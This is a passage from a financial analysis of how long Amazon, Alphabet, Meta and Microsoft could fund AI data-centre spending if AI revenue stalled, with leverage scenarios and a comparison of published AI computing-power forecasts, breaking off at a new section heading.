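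The bank was badly wrong about spending, but its forecast of operating cash flow has been about right so far. It expected the five companies' cash flow to rise from $577 billion in 2025 to $1.1 trillion in 2029, or about 17.5% a year, which would put 2026 at roughly $680 billion. Oracle generated $32 billion in its last financial year, and the other four generated about $660 billion over the latest year. Eleven months after making these forecasts, the bank forecast a deficit for 2027.

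S&P has also pushed back its forecast for the recovery. Earlier in 2026, it expected the four companies and Oracle to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK. By August, with SpaceX added to the group, it expected no recovery until 2029.

Arete's $1.8 trillion forecast looks low if it covers 2026 to 2028. The companies' plans for 2026 and the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald thinks likely for 2027 add up to about $1.73 trillion, which would leave only $70 billion for 2028. The forecast is more plausible if the period starts in 2027. The underlying businesses would then generate $1.2 trillion over two years, or $600 billion a year, which is near the top of the earlier estimated range for legacy cash flow.

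Visible Alpha's total implies that capex growth will slow sharply. If the $5.3 trillion covers 2026 to 2030, and the five companies spend about $800 billion in 2026, capex has to grow only about 14% a year to reach that total. The four companies' capex grew 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

### How much AI revenue do the forecasts need?

The bank analysts' figures depend on rapid growth in AI revenue. Adding their capex forecasts back to free cash flow gives operating cash flow of about $800 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.06 trillion in 2027, an increase of a third. Both figures are probably too high for the four companies, because the analysts' $860 billion of capex is well above the companies' own plans and may include finance leases or another company. But older businesses alone could hardly produce that growth. If their cash flow grew 15% and cash from AI stayed flat, the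 total would rise by only 12.5%.

According to 中财网, analysts expect free cash flow to rise well above its 2020–2024 peak once the new data centres are in full use, and they do not see the recent borrowing as a sign of financial stress. S&P also models faster revenue growth in 2028. Amazon projects that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise its annual revenue from the current pace of $184 billion to about $360 billion.

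These expectations are reasonable given how fast cloud revenue is growing. But a forecast that assumes them cannot show how long the companies could keep spending if the expectations proved wrong.

### A calculation in which AI revenue stalls

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It freezes the cash the companies earn from AI at today's level, lets their older businesses grow, and tracks how much they would have to borrow:

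**net debt next year = net debt now + capex + dividends + interest − operating cash flow**

The runway ends when net debt divided by EBITDA passes a chosen limit. The inputs below are in billions of dollars.

| | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy cash flow | 122 | 149 | 131 | 150 | 550 |
| Cash flow from AI, held constant | 46 | 31 | 0 | 33 | 110 |
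| Capex in 2026 | 220 | 200 | 140 | 170 | 730 |
| Dividends and buybacks | 0 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 55 |
| Net debt at the end of 2026 | 100 | −100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

(Rounding explains why the legacy figures do not quite add up.)

Legacy cash flow of $550 billion is near the middle of the earlier estimate. The other $110 billion of current cash flow comes from AI, and the table divides it among the three cloud companies in proportion to their cloud revenue. Meta's $131 billion is its third-quarter cash flow multiplied by four. Its cash flow for the first nine months was $96.9 billion (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*), which gives almost the same annual rate.

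Net debt is the least certain input. S&P's figures and Alphabet's share sales suggest that Alphabet will end 2026 with about $100 billion more cash than debt, before any acquisitions. Meta's figure includes its 2026 deficit and some leases but not its planned share sale. The figures for Amazon and Microsoft are guesses, consistent with FactSet's finding that both were well below their rating thresholds in July.

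Finance leases can be counted twice in the calculation. Microsoft's capex already includes new finance leases, so the calculation does not add the lease debt separately. Meta's capex plan includes repayments of lease principal, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). A repayment reduces cash and lease debt by the same amount, so treating it as new spending slightly overstates Meta's borrowing. Amazon's plan leaves out new finance leases, so the calculation understates its borrowing.

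In this scenario, the companies pay 5.5% interest on any net debt they add after 2026, about what Microsoft pays on its new ten-year bonds. Operating cash flow already reflects most of the interest on earlier debt. As in the earlier estimate of the group's headroom, operating cash flow before the added interest serves as a proxy for EBITDA.

Recent sales growth suggests 5% to 15% as a reasonable range for legacy growth. In the third quarter, Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, grew 11%, Xinhua reports. Amazon's retail segments grew 5% to 6%, and would have grown faster had Prime Day not moved to the second quarter. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports 17% growth for Microsoft's commercial office software and a 3% decline for its devices and consumer division. Meta grew 26%, above the range. Cash flow may grow faster or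 slower than sales, depending on costs.

Suppose capex grows 25% a year and legacy cash flow grows 10%. In 2027, capex is $913 billion, dividends and buybacks total $55 billion, and operating cash flow is $715 billion. Net debt rises by $253 billion to $353 billion, or 0.49x operating cash flow. In 2028, capex reaches $1,141 billion, operating cash flow is $776 billion, and the added interest is $14 billion. Net debt reaches $787 billion by the end of the year, or 1.01x, so the group passes 1.0x almost exactly two years after the end of 2026.

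### Does capex growth matter more than the debt limit?

The next table shows how many years after the end of 2026 the four companies together pass each limit. Dates within a year assume that leverage rises evenly between year-ends.

| Capex growth per year | Legacy growth per year | 1.0x | 2.0x | 3.0x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5%, 10% or 15% | never | never | never |
| 25% | 5% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
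| 25% | 10% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 25% | 15% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 70% | 5% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 15% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Capex growth matters more overall than the debt limit, because slowing it enough removes any limit on how long the spending can last. But while capex is growing quickly, raising the debt limit can help just as much. With 10% legacy growth and capex growing 25% a year, raising the debt limit from 1.0x to 3.0x adds 2.3 years. Slowing capex growth from 70% to 25% while keeping the debt limit at 1.0x adds only about one year.

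If AI spending grows 70% a year, little else affects how long it could last. The 2028 deficit alone would be about $1.4 trillion, nearly twice that year's operating cash flow, so each additional 1.0x of permitted leverage would extend the spending by about six months. Growth in the older businesses would also make little difference, because it cannot keep up with spending that nearly triples in two years.

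The companies could sustain the spending for much longer if capex grew more slowly. If capex grew 14% a year, as Visible Alpha's total implies, and legacy cash flow grew 10%, leverage would reach 1.0x around the start of 2030 and about 1.4x by the end of that year. The companies could therefore spend as much as analysts expect through 2030 even if AI revenue stalled now, though probably with lower credit ratings. If capex grew 10% a year, leverage would pass 1.0x after 4.3 years and 2.0x after 9.3 years.

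The later dates may be too optimistic because they were calculated without a limit on how much investors can lend. With capex growing 25% and legacy cash flow 10%, the companies would have to raise about $430 billion in 2028, $680 billion in 2029 and $1 trillion in 2030. The whole US investment-grade bond market probably grows by only $400 billion to $800 billion a year. The companies can also borrow abroad and sell shares, but well before leverage reached 3.0x, they would probably struggle to raise the money they needed.

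### Could flat spending continue indefinitely?

Flat spending of $730 billion a year is sustainable from a lender's point of view as long as the older businesses keep growing. If they grow at 5%, leverage peaks at 0.43x around 2030 and then falls, because operating cash flow eventually exceeds capex, dividends and interest combined. The tax savings described earlier would fade if purchases stopped growing, but losing as much as $44 billion of those savings a year would raise peak leverage only to about 0.6x.

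How long the spending could last depends heavily on the level at which it flattens. The table compares capex that stays at $730 billion with capex that rises to $1 trillion in 2027 and stays there.

| Legacy growth per year | Highest leverage at $730 billion a year | Highest leverage at $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | keeps rising, passes 1.0x in 2031 | keeps rising, passes 1.0x in 2028 |
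| 5% | 0.4x | 3.1x |
| 10% | 0.2x | 1.3x |
| 15% | 0.2x | 0.8x |

The companies could probably afford to hold spending at $1 trillion if cash flow from their older businesses grows 10% a year, though their leverage would pass 1.0x in early 2029 and stay above it for several years. If that cash flow grows 5% a year, they would still be adding debt in the mid-2030s. One more year of rapid spending growth would therefore make them much more dependent on their older businesses.

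A recession could also make flat spending risky. Suppose cash flow from the older businesses fell 20% in 2027 and then grew 5% a year, while capex stayed at $730 billion. Leverage would pass 1.0x in early 2029 and 2.0x around the end of 2032, then peak at about 2.3x. The peak would be lower, at about 1.4x, if the companies lost all cash flow from AI but their older businesses still grew 5% a year.

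The calculation leaves out the cost of running the new data centres. If the data centres had no customers, the companies could leave many of the chips switched off, but they would still pay for security, maintenance and some electricity. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that several trillion dollars of new equipment would bring in no additional revenue, which is extremely pessimistic.

Shareholders might lose patience long before lenders do. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying that about 65% of its recent technical spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres. If all four companies had the same mix, they would spend about $475 billion a year on equipment. After six years at that rate, annual depreciation on the equipment would also be about $475 billion, and the new buildings would add roughly $60 billion if they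 lasted 25 years.

At 5% legacy growth, operating cash flow would be about $850 billion in 2032, leaving a little over $300 billion after depreciation. The four companies now earn about $510 billion a year in operating profit. The comparison is rough because operating cash flow is measured after tax and before stock compensation, but profit would clearly fall. At 10% growth, about $550 billion would be left, so profit might barely grow for six years instead of falling steeply.

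If spending stayed flat, the total stock of equipment would also eventually stop growing. From the seventh year, each year's purchases would only replace machines bought six years earlier, although the same money might buy more or better machines.

### Which company would reach its limit first?

Amazon would reach 1.0x first, and Alphabet would usually reach it last. In the table, the first figure in each range is for legacy growth of 5% a year and the second is for 15%. Growth of 10% gives results in between.

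| Company | Highest leverage with flat capex | Years to 1.0x, capex +25% | Years to 2.0x, capex +25% | Years to 3.0x, capex +25% | Years to 1.0x, capex +70% | Years to 2.0x, capex +70% | Years to 3.0x, capex +70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5x to 0.7x | 0.7–1.0 | 1.9–2.5 | 2.7–3.7 | 0.4 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Alphabet | no net debt | 2.5–3.3 | 3.3–4.7 | 4.0–5.8 | 1.3–1.5 | 1.8–2.1 | 2.2–2.4 |
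| Meta | 0.4x | 1.6–2.8 | 3.0–5.0 | 3.8–6.6 | 0.8–1.0 | 1.5–1.8 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Microsoft | 0.4x to 0.3x | 1.8–2.7 | 3.1–4.8 | 4.0–6.3 | 1.0–1.1 | 1.6–1.9 | 2.1–2.4 |

Amazon's capex is already about 30% higher than its operating cash flow, so even flat spending would take its leverage past 1.0x if its older businesses grew only 5% a year. Its result is also the most sensitive to the guess about current debt. Amazon can fairly reply that AWS is growing fast and a complete stall in AI sales is unlikely. But its plan to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 depends more on such growth than the other companies' plans do.

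Alphabet's advantage comes mostly from its cash. At 25% capex growth, Meta and Microsoft catch up with Alphabet at the higher limits, because Alphabet's capex is larger and a $100 billion head start matters less as deficits grow.

Meta's results depend most on its older business, advertising, which provides all of its cash flow in the calculation. The results are consistent with S&P's warning that Meta could pass 1.0x as early as 2027, since S&P expects Meta's capex to rise by about 60% that year.

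The combined results hide these differences. If capex grows 25% and legacy cash flow grows 5%, the group reaches 1.0x in 1.7 years, but Amazon reaches it a year earlier. Amazon might then keep spending because of competition and accept a lower credit rating, or it might slow down while Alphabet gains market share.

### What would move the date?

Selling shares or ending dividends would delay the group from reaching its limits by only a few months. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from a base case of 25% capex growth and 10% legacy growth. In the base case, the group passes 1.0x after 2.0 years and 2.0x after 3.3 years.

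| Change | Effect on the 1.0x date | Effect on the 2.0x date |
|---|---|---|
| The companies sell $100 billion of shares in 2027 | 2 months later | 2 months later |
| They sell $100 billion of shares every year | 5 months later | 6 months later |
| They end all dividends and buybacks | 3 months later | 3 months later |
| Leases they have already signed begin evenly over 2027–2030 | 6 months earlier | 7 months earlier |
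| They pay 9% interest instead of 5.5% | less than a month earlier | less than a month earlier |
| They start with net debt of $330 billion | 7 months earlier | 3 months earlier |
| EBITDA is 20% higher than operating cash flow | 3 months later | 5 months later |
| Capex grows 14% a year instead of 25% | 13 months later | 26 months later |

A share sale matters more when one company keeps all the money. Meta's planned $97.5 billion sale would delay its own 1.0x date by 12 to 15 months if its capex grew 25% a year, and by about six months if it grew 70%. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, according to Rijo, so share sales of $100 billion a year across the group would be about twice Alphabet's recent pace.

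Cutting dividends would mainly help Microsoft, which pays most of them. Amazon pays none. The companies could lose the savings by investing more in AI labs, which uses cash but doesn't count as capex or dividends. Bank of America, using International Monetary Fund data, estimates that hyperscalers' equity investments in AI companies total about $300 billion, according to 观点网. Investing another $50 billion a year would cancel most of what the companies saved by ending dividends.

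The lease test adds the roughly $570 billion of lease debt estimated earlier, spread evenly over four years. It does not also subtract rent from operating cash flow, because the lease debt already accounts for it. The test probably overstates the effect somewhat, because any of Microsoft's leases that qualify as finance leases will also appear in its capex when they begin. Some of the debt will also arrive later than the test assumes, since Fitzgerald reports that Meta's leases in Texas and Louisiana start in 2028 and 2029.

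Even if capex stays flat at $730 billion a year, with legacy growth of 5%, leases would raise peak leverage from 0.4x to about 1.2x. Alphabet alone had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not started by the end of September. If all of that were rent paid over 15 years, its present value would be about $105 billion, enough to use up Alphabet's net cash in the calculation.

Interest rates have little effect on the dates because most of the new debt pays for equipment, not interest. The 9% rate in the test is roughly the yield on Oracle's bonds. Bank of America estimates that separate companies that own data centres backed by a hyperscaler's credit pay 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points more to borrow than the hyperscaler itself, a smaller increase than the one in the test. Higher rates could still make a new data centre unprofitable, which might lead managers to cancel it.

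The choice of earnings measure matters a little more. Alphabet's third-quarter operating income plus depreciation comes to $196 billion at an annual rate, 9% more than its latest annual operating cash flow. Adding back the cost of paying staff in shares raises the total to $230 billion, 28% more than that cash flow. Lenders who used measures like these would let the companies borrow for a few months longer.

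The companies could stay at or below 1.0x for another year even if AI revenue remained lower than capex. With capex growing 25% a year and legacy cash flow growing 10%, they would stay within that limit through the end of 2029 if their cash flow from AI grew about 45% a year, from $110 billion to roughly $335 billion. The three large cloud businesses' total revenue grew 56% over the latest year, and their AI sales probably grew faster. Staying below 1.0x through 2030 would require even faster growth in cash flow from AI, because capex would by then be approaching $1.8 trillion.

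## What do forecasts of AI computing power assume about money?

Most forecasts of AI computing power assume no limit on funding. They extend a past growth rate, or slow it from a date the forecaster chooses, without estimating what anyone could afford. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, calculated in 2025 that a leading training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He argued that if nobody could pay $770 billion, growth in the computing power of such systems would slow from 3.55x a year to about 1.4x.

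A ceiling on spending would slow the growth of AI computing power but not stop it, because companies would still add chips every year and newer chips do more computing per dollar. If the four companies held capex at its 2026 level, their total AI computing power would grow about sixfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030.

### How fast is computing power growing?

Forecasters often count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 million to 16 million were running in data centres.

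The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. Growth of 2.5x would bring sales to about 33 million in 2026.

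Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total stock of AI computing power grew 2.6x over the latest year. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x over the same period, so a forecast based on raw computing power can understate what new chips add for some uses.

Higher spending explains only part of this growth. In 2025 new capacity grew 2.7x, while the hyperscalers' capex rose 70% and chips became about 30% more cost-effective. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2, leaving a factor of about 1.2 unexplained. Some of it probably came from companies spending a larger share of their capex on chips, and some from other buyers. That share cannot keep rising for long. Short-lived assets already make up about 75% of Microsoft's capex, and raising that to 100% would buy only a third more equipment for the same total.

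### Where does money enter the forecasts?

Some models leave out money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, or grows 4x a year. It also assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, and so doubles every year. If computing power grew 2.6x a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for the world, research capacity would take about 17 months to double. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025, so the paper's growth rate suits a fast-growing AI lab better than it suits the world.

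Other forecasters include a slowdown but choose its timing by judgement. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, models when AI will automate AI research. It assumes that computing power grows 2.6x a year until 2029, and that growth then declines steadily from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058. The model uses ranges for most of its other inputs but only one path for computing power, so its results do not show how an earlier financing limit would change the forecast. If computing power grew 1.4x a year in 2030 and 2031 instead of about 2x, there would be about half as much of it by 2032, the model's median forecast for 99% automation.

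METR chose its path for computing power after 2030 to approximate the one used by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. That group's model allows growth to slow as investment, chip production and energy reach limits, but it takes the path of computing power as an input. The AI Futures Project said in its mid-2026 update that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier, so the financing strains of 2026 had not led it to expect slower progress overall.

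In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how many calculations OpenAI could buy with the money it forecasts spending on computing through 2030. They assumed that the number of calculations a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In their projection, OpenAI's computing power grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

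They then estimated the effect on AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system can complete with a given reliability:

**future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)**

The length of tasks that AI systems can complete had been doubling every seven months, so halving the growth rate of computing power would stretch that to 14 months. Systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% reliability would be seven years. These delays assume that computing power, rather than researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. If AI systems could speed up research without many more chips, a shortage of money would delay progress less. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and OpenAI's spending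 plans have changed since they wrote.

In the AI 2027 *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates growth in AI computing power from chip supply, multiplying growth of 1.35x a year in chip efficiency by 1.65x a year in chip production to get about 2.25x a year through 2027. After that, he expects limits on making silicon wafers to cut production growth to about 1.25x a year. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, total growth would then be about 1.7x a year.

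In Dean's forecast, money never limits growth because AI revenue arrives in time to pay for it. He projects that the leading AI company will have revenue of $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, against computing costs of $40 billion and $100 billion. His figures for computing power have held up well. He projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's 20 million, and expected 25 million more in 2026, compared with the 33 million that recent growth implies. But he put spending on AI data centres at $600 billion in 2026, while Epoch AI expects AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, so each dollar has apparently bought less computing power than he expected.

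In GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, investors spend heavily on chips and factories because they expect automation to bring vast returns later. This reasoning does not limit their investment to what their cash flow can cover. The optimal investment in the model is $25 trillion immediately, a result that Epoch AI calls dubious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ties funding more closely to sales. It warns that companies may sharply cut large investments if they fail to produce revenue, which would substantially slow the 5x yearly growth in computing power used for training.

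| Forecast | Growth in computing power per year | Treatment of funding |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | 4x | left out |
| METR | 2.6x until 2029, then 2x falling to 1.25x | slowdown chosen by judgement |
| Whitfill and colleagues | near the past trend until about 2028, then slower | OpenAI's spending forecast |
| Dean | 2.25x through 2027 | AI revenue covers the cost |
| GATE | rapid, with no fixed rate | expected returns from automation |
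| Nesov | 3.55x until about 2028, then 1.4x | a limit on the cost of one training system |

No forecast in the table derives its limit from companies' cash flow, debt and ability to sell shares. Nesov comes closest.

### Nesov's calculation

Nesov considered the largest system one AI company could use to train a model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. By 2024 the leading systems had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. For 2026 he expected a system of 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to more than a million H100s and costing $22 billion to $28 billion.

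Computing power therefore grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year. The cost rises about 2.35x a year between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, it would reach roughly $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first sum was borderline plausible and the second probably impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then.

Once a company cannot increase its budget, the computing power it can buy grows only as fast as price-performance improves, which Nesov put at 1.4x a year. From 2022 to 2028, growth of 3.55x a year multiplies computing power by about 2,000. Another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4x a year would take more than 22 years, until about 2050.

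Nesov predicted the slowdown only if AI falls short of transformative commercial success, which he said he did not particularly expect. He also accepted a correction from a critic who, reasoning from chip production, argued that spending would probably keep rising slowly, at perhaps 1.1x a year, as AI spread through the economy. Combined with better chips, this would increase computing power by about 1.55x a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. Cheaper chips could also help, since Nvidia's profit margin is a large part of the cost. But Nesov estimated that cutting the margin as far as possible would bring that date forward by less than three years, because it can be cut only once.

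#### How have his assumptions fared?

The cost of the largest systems has risen roughly as Nesov forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. Nesov's figures leave out buildings and power equipment, which he thought would add $60 billion to the $140 billion system of 2028. If they added the same proportion to his 2026 system, it would cost $31 billion to $40 billion in total. New Carlisle fits that range, though it has less computing power than he expected for the money. Epoch AI also finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year.

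His price-performance figure now looks slightly high. Epoch AI uses an improvement of about 30% a year, and at that rate the second 2,000-fold increase would take 29 years.

Companies have proved willing to spend much more than Nesov allowed for. In 2025 he assumed a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion of capex a year, but Amazon alone plans about $220 billion for 2026. A $140 billion training system would cost less than a fifth of the four companies' combined planned capex for that year. The $770 billion system would still cost more than all of it, so his doubts about that system remain reasonable.

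AI revenue has also grown faster than he expected. He suggested that a mildly useful product for everyone in the world might earn a company around $100 billion a year, and that AI companies could stay near that level for a while if their systems did not get much better. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that level by July 2026. OpenAI's sales were flat in the autumn, however, which is a reason not to project the earlier growth very far ahead.

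Nesov has since forecast a milder slowdown. In his 2026 projections, the computing power used in the largest run of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model, grows elevenfold between 2028 and 2031. That is about 2.2x a year, well below the past rate but well above 1.4x.

A collapse in funding might also do less damage than the drop from 3.55x to 1.4x suggests. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that models in 2031 could have 200 to 400 times the computing power of current ones, and that a burst bubble might reduce this by a factor of up to three. Dividing the low estimate by three still gives a nearly 70-fold increase.

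Earlier warnings of a slowdown came too soon. After the record-breaking models of 2020, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that high costs and limited chip supply would soon slow the growth of training compute, and might already have begun to. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. But the costs were far smaller then, and the largest companies could easily pay them from existing profits.

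### Do longer construction times slow growth?

Epoch AI gives another reason to expect a slowdown, even if investors have plenty of money. Investors are unsure what AI will earn, so they prefer to expand in stages and check the returns from each before paying for the next. Larger stages take longer to build, so each check comes later.

A company that needs less than $30 million of computing can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. A data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. Investment of around $300 billion may require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

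Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to this lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. If lead times lengthen, the delays would add up from one stage to the next and push the date to about 2035.

The argument assumes that investors will wait to see what current data centres earn before they commit more money, but recent contracts suggest that they often do not. The four companies and Oracle signed their $2.8 trillion of commitments before they knew what those centres would earn. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

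Builders can also shorten some lead times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Epoch AI accepts that lead times might grow only half as fast as it estimates, but it remains confident that longer lead times will slow growth.

Long construction times also make an expansion harder to finance, because the owner carries the debt for longer before the first customer pays. Forecasts that treat construction delays and funding separately omit this effect.

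### How to turn a spending limit into computing power

A limit in dollars becomes a limit on computing power in two steps:

**new compute = spending × share spent on chips × compute per dollar**

**stock next year = stock now + new compute − retired chips**

If the four companies' capex is $730 billion in 2026 and about 60% goes on processors and servers, as FactSet estimates, they will spend $438 billion on that equipment. Dean projected that the large companies would spend $20,000 to $23,000 on servers for each H100-equivalent in 2025. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% in a year, a cost of $22,000 falls to about $17,000. At that price, $438 billion buys about 26 million H100-equivalents.

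That is probably a little high, because some of the servers do ordinary computing, but it is close to an estimate based on chip sales. The four companies and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 71% of the 33 million expected for 2026 is about 23 million.

At the same 71% share, the five companies would have had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table assigns one million of these to Oracle, which is a guess, and starts the other four at 13 million. It assumes compute per dollar improves 30% a year and companies retire chips after five years. Figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

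| Year | Added, capex flat | Retired | Stock at year end, capex flat | Growth in stock | Stock at year end, capex +25% a year | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 26 | 0 | 39 | 3.0x | 39 | 3.0x |
| 2027 | 34 | 0 | 73 | 1.9x | 81 | 2.1x |
| 2028 | 44 | 0 | 117 | 1.6x | 150 | 1.8x |
| 2029 | 57 | 4 | 170 | 1.5x | 258 | 1.7x |
| 2030 | 74 | 9 | 235 | 1.4x | 430 | 1.7x |
| 2031 | 97 | 26 | 306 | 1.3x | 698 | 1.6x |

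When spending stops growing, growth in the stock of computing power takes several years to slow to the rate at which chips improve. In 2027 the companies add almost as much computing power as they owned at the end of 2026, so the stock nearly doubles on a flat budget. By 2031 the large purchases of 2026 are wearing out, and growth settles at 1.3x a year. A forecaster who switched straight from 3x to 1.3x growth in 2027 would put the stock at the end of 2030 at about 111 million, less than half the figure in the table.

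Assuming that chips last six years instead of five would raise the 2031 stock by less than 10%, because the older chips are a small part of the total.

Much more depends on chips continuing to improve. If compute per dollar stopped improving after 2026, the companies would add 26 million H100-equivalents every year and their total would level off at 130 million in 2030. Improvement would probably slow somewhat if spending stopped growing, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. But a flat market might also force them to accept lower profit margins, which would make chips cheaper for a few years.

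#### What the rise in memory prices does

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and memory prices rose sharply in 2026. If memory makes up a quarter of a server's cost and its price doubles, the server costs 25% more. The same $438 billion then buys about 21 million H100-equivalents instead of 26 million.

If memory stayed that expensive, the stock under flat capex would reach 188 million at the end of 2030 instead of 235 million. That equals losing about ten months of improvement in price-performance. If prices returned to normal in 2028, the lasting loss would be about 12 million, or 5% of the 2030 stock. A temporary rise in memory prices therefore affects a long-range forecast much less than one for 2027.

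Price rises also make capex a poor measure of growth in computing power, because part of the increase in the companies' 2026 spending paid for the same amount of memory at a higher price.

Epoch AI reports that the price of renting chips also rose, by about 30% in 2026. A lab with a fixed budget would get about 23% less computing if it paid the new price for all of it. The cloud companies that own the chips receive the extra money, which helps them pay for their next data centres.

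### What would a cap on the four companies leave out?

Other companies own close to 30% of the world's AI computing power, and they could keep growing after the four reached their limit. Suppose the four account for 23 million of the 33 million H100-equivalents added in 2026. If they held spending flat in 2027 while everyone else's additions grew 2.5x, the world would add about 55 million, which is 1.7x the 2026 figure, compared with 2.5x if all buyers kept up the recent pace. The others would have to fund this growth, though, and some rely on the four as customers. Meta, for example, has signed large contracts with the cloud company CoreWeave.

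A single lab's computing power could grow faster than the world's if the lab took a larger share of what already exists. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their computing power grew a third faster than the world's, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

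After that, the labs' computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total, so a limit on total spending would slow them a few years late, and then quite suddenly. To keep computing power growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its capex every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means more than $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

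Total spending is even less closely linked to the cost of one training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computing for current leading runs costs about $500 million and expects the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. A $10 billion run would equal 1.4% of the four companies' planned capex for 2026.

A run costs much less than the system it uses, because the system goes on to do other work. Nesov assumed that a run takes about three and a half months, which is 6% of a chip's five-year life, so a run on the whole $140 billion system would use up about $8 billion worth of hardware. But the company still needs someone to finance the full $140 billion first, which is why he treated the system's cost as the limit.

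Labs can also move computing power from other work into their largest runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that most research computing goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the labs never release. A lab that uses 20% of its research computing for its final run could double the size of that run by raising the share to 40%, without new chips. It would have less left for experiments, so its algorithms might improve more slowly.

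## Does financing, revenue or physical supply limit the buildout first?

Late deliveries and shortages of chips and power held back the four companies in 2026 more than money did. Customers wanted more computing than the companies could supply, and none of their published spending plans shows a cut for lack of funds. But smaller cloud companies are already short of money, and financing could become the tighter limit for the four by about 2028. How much the four can borrow by then will depend heavily on AI revenue.

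### Three views of what stops the spending

People who see revenue as the limit argue that investors pay only for what they expect to get back. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their capex. That overstates the danger for companies whose older businesses could repay their present debts within a year or so, but a solvent company can still decide to stop building. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors on a July call that the company would slow its purchases of processors if demand changed. Processors are the largest part of Microsoft's capex and arrive relatively soon after it orders them, so it could cut spending quickly. On the same call, chief executive Satya Nadella said that people in the industry were reading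 about 1873, when a US railway boom ended in a financial panic.

Semafor's 2025 argument suggests that financing is the first limit instead. If rich companies can cover missing AI revenue for years, they will stop spending only when they run out of cash and willing investors. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, thinks that point is getting closer. He expects the data centres to be built eventually, but more slowly, because funding has become harder to find and more expensive.

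Moody's puts more weight on physical supply. It expects demand for AI computing to hold up in 2027, while shortages of chips and power make data centres slower and more expensive to build, 界面新闻 reports. If suppliers cannot deliver faster, extra spending would mostly raise prices.

### Microsoft's missing $5 billion

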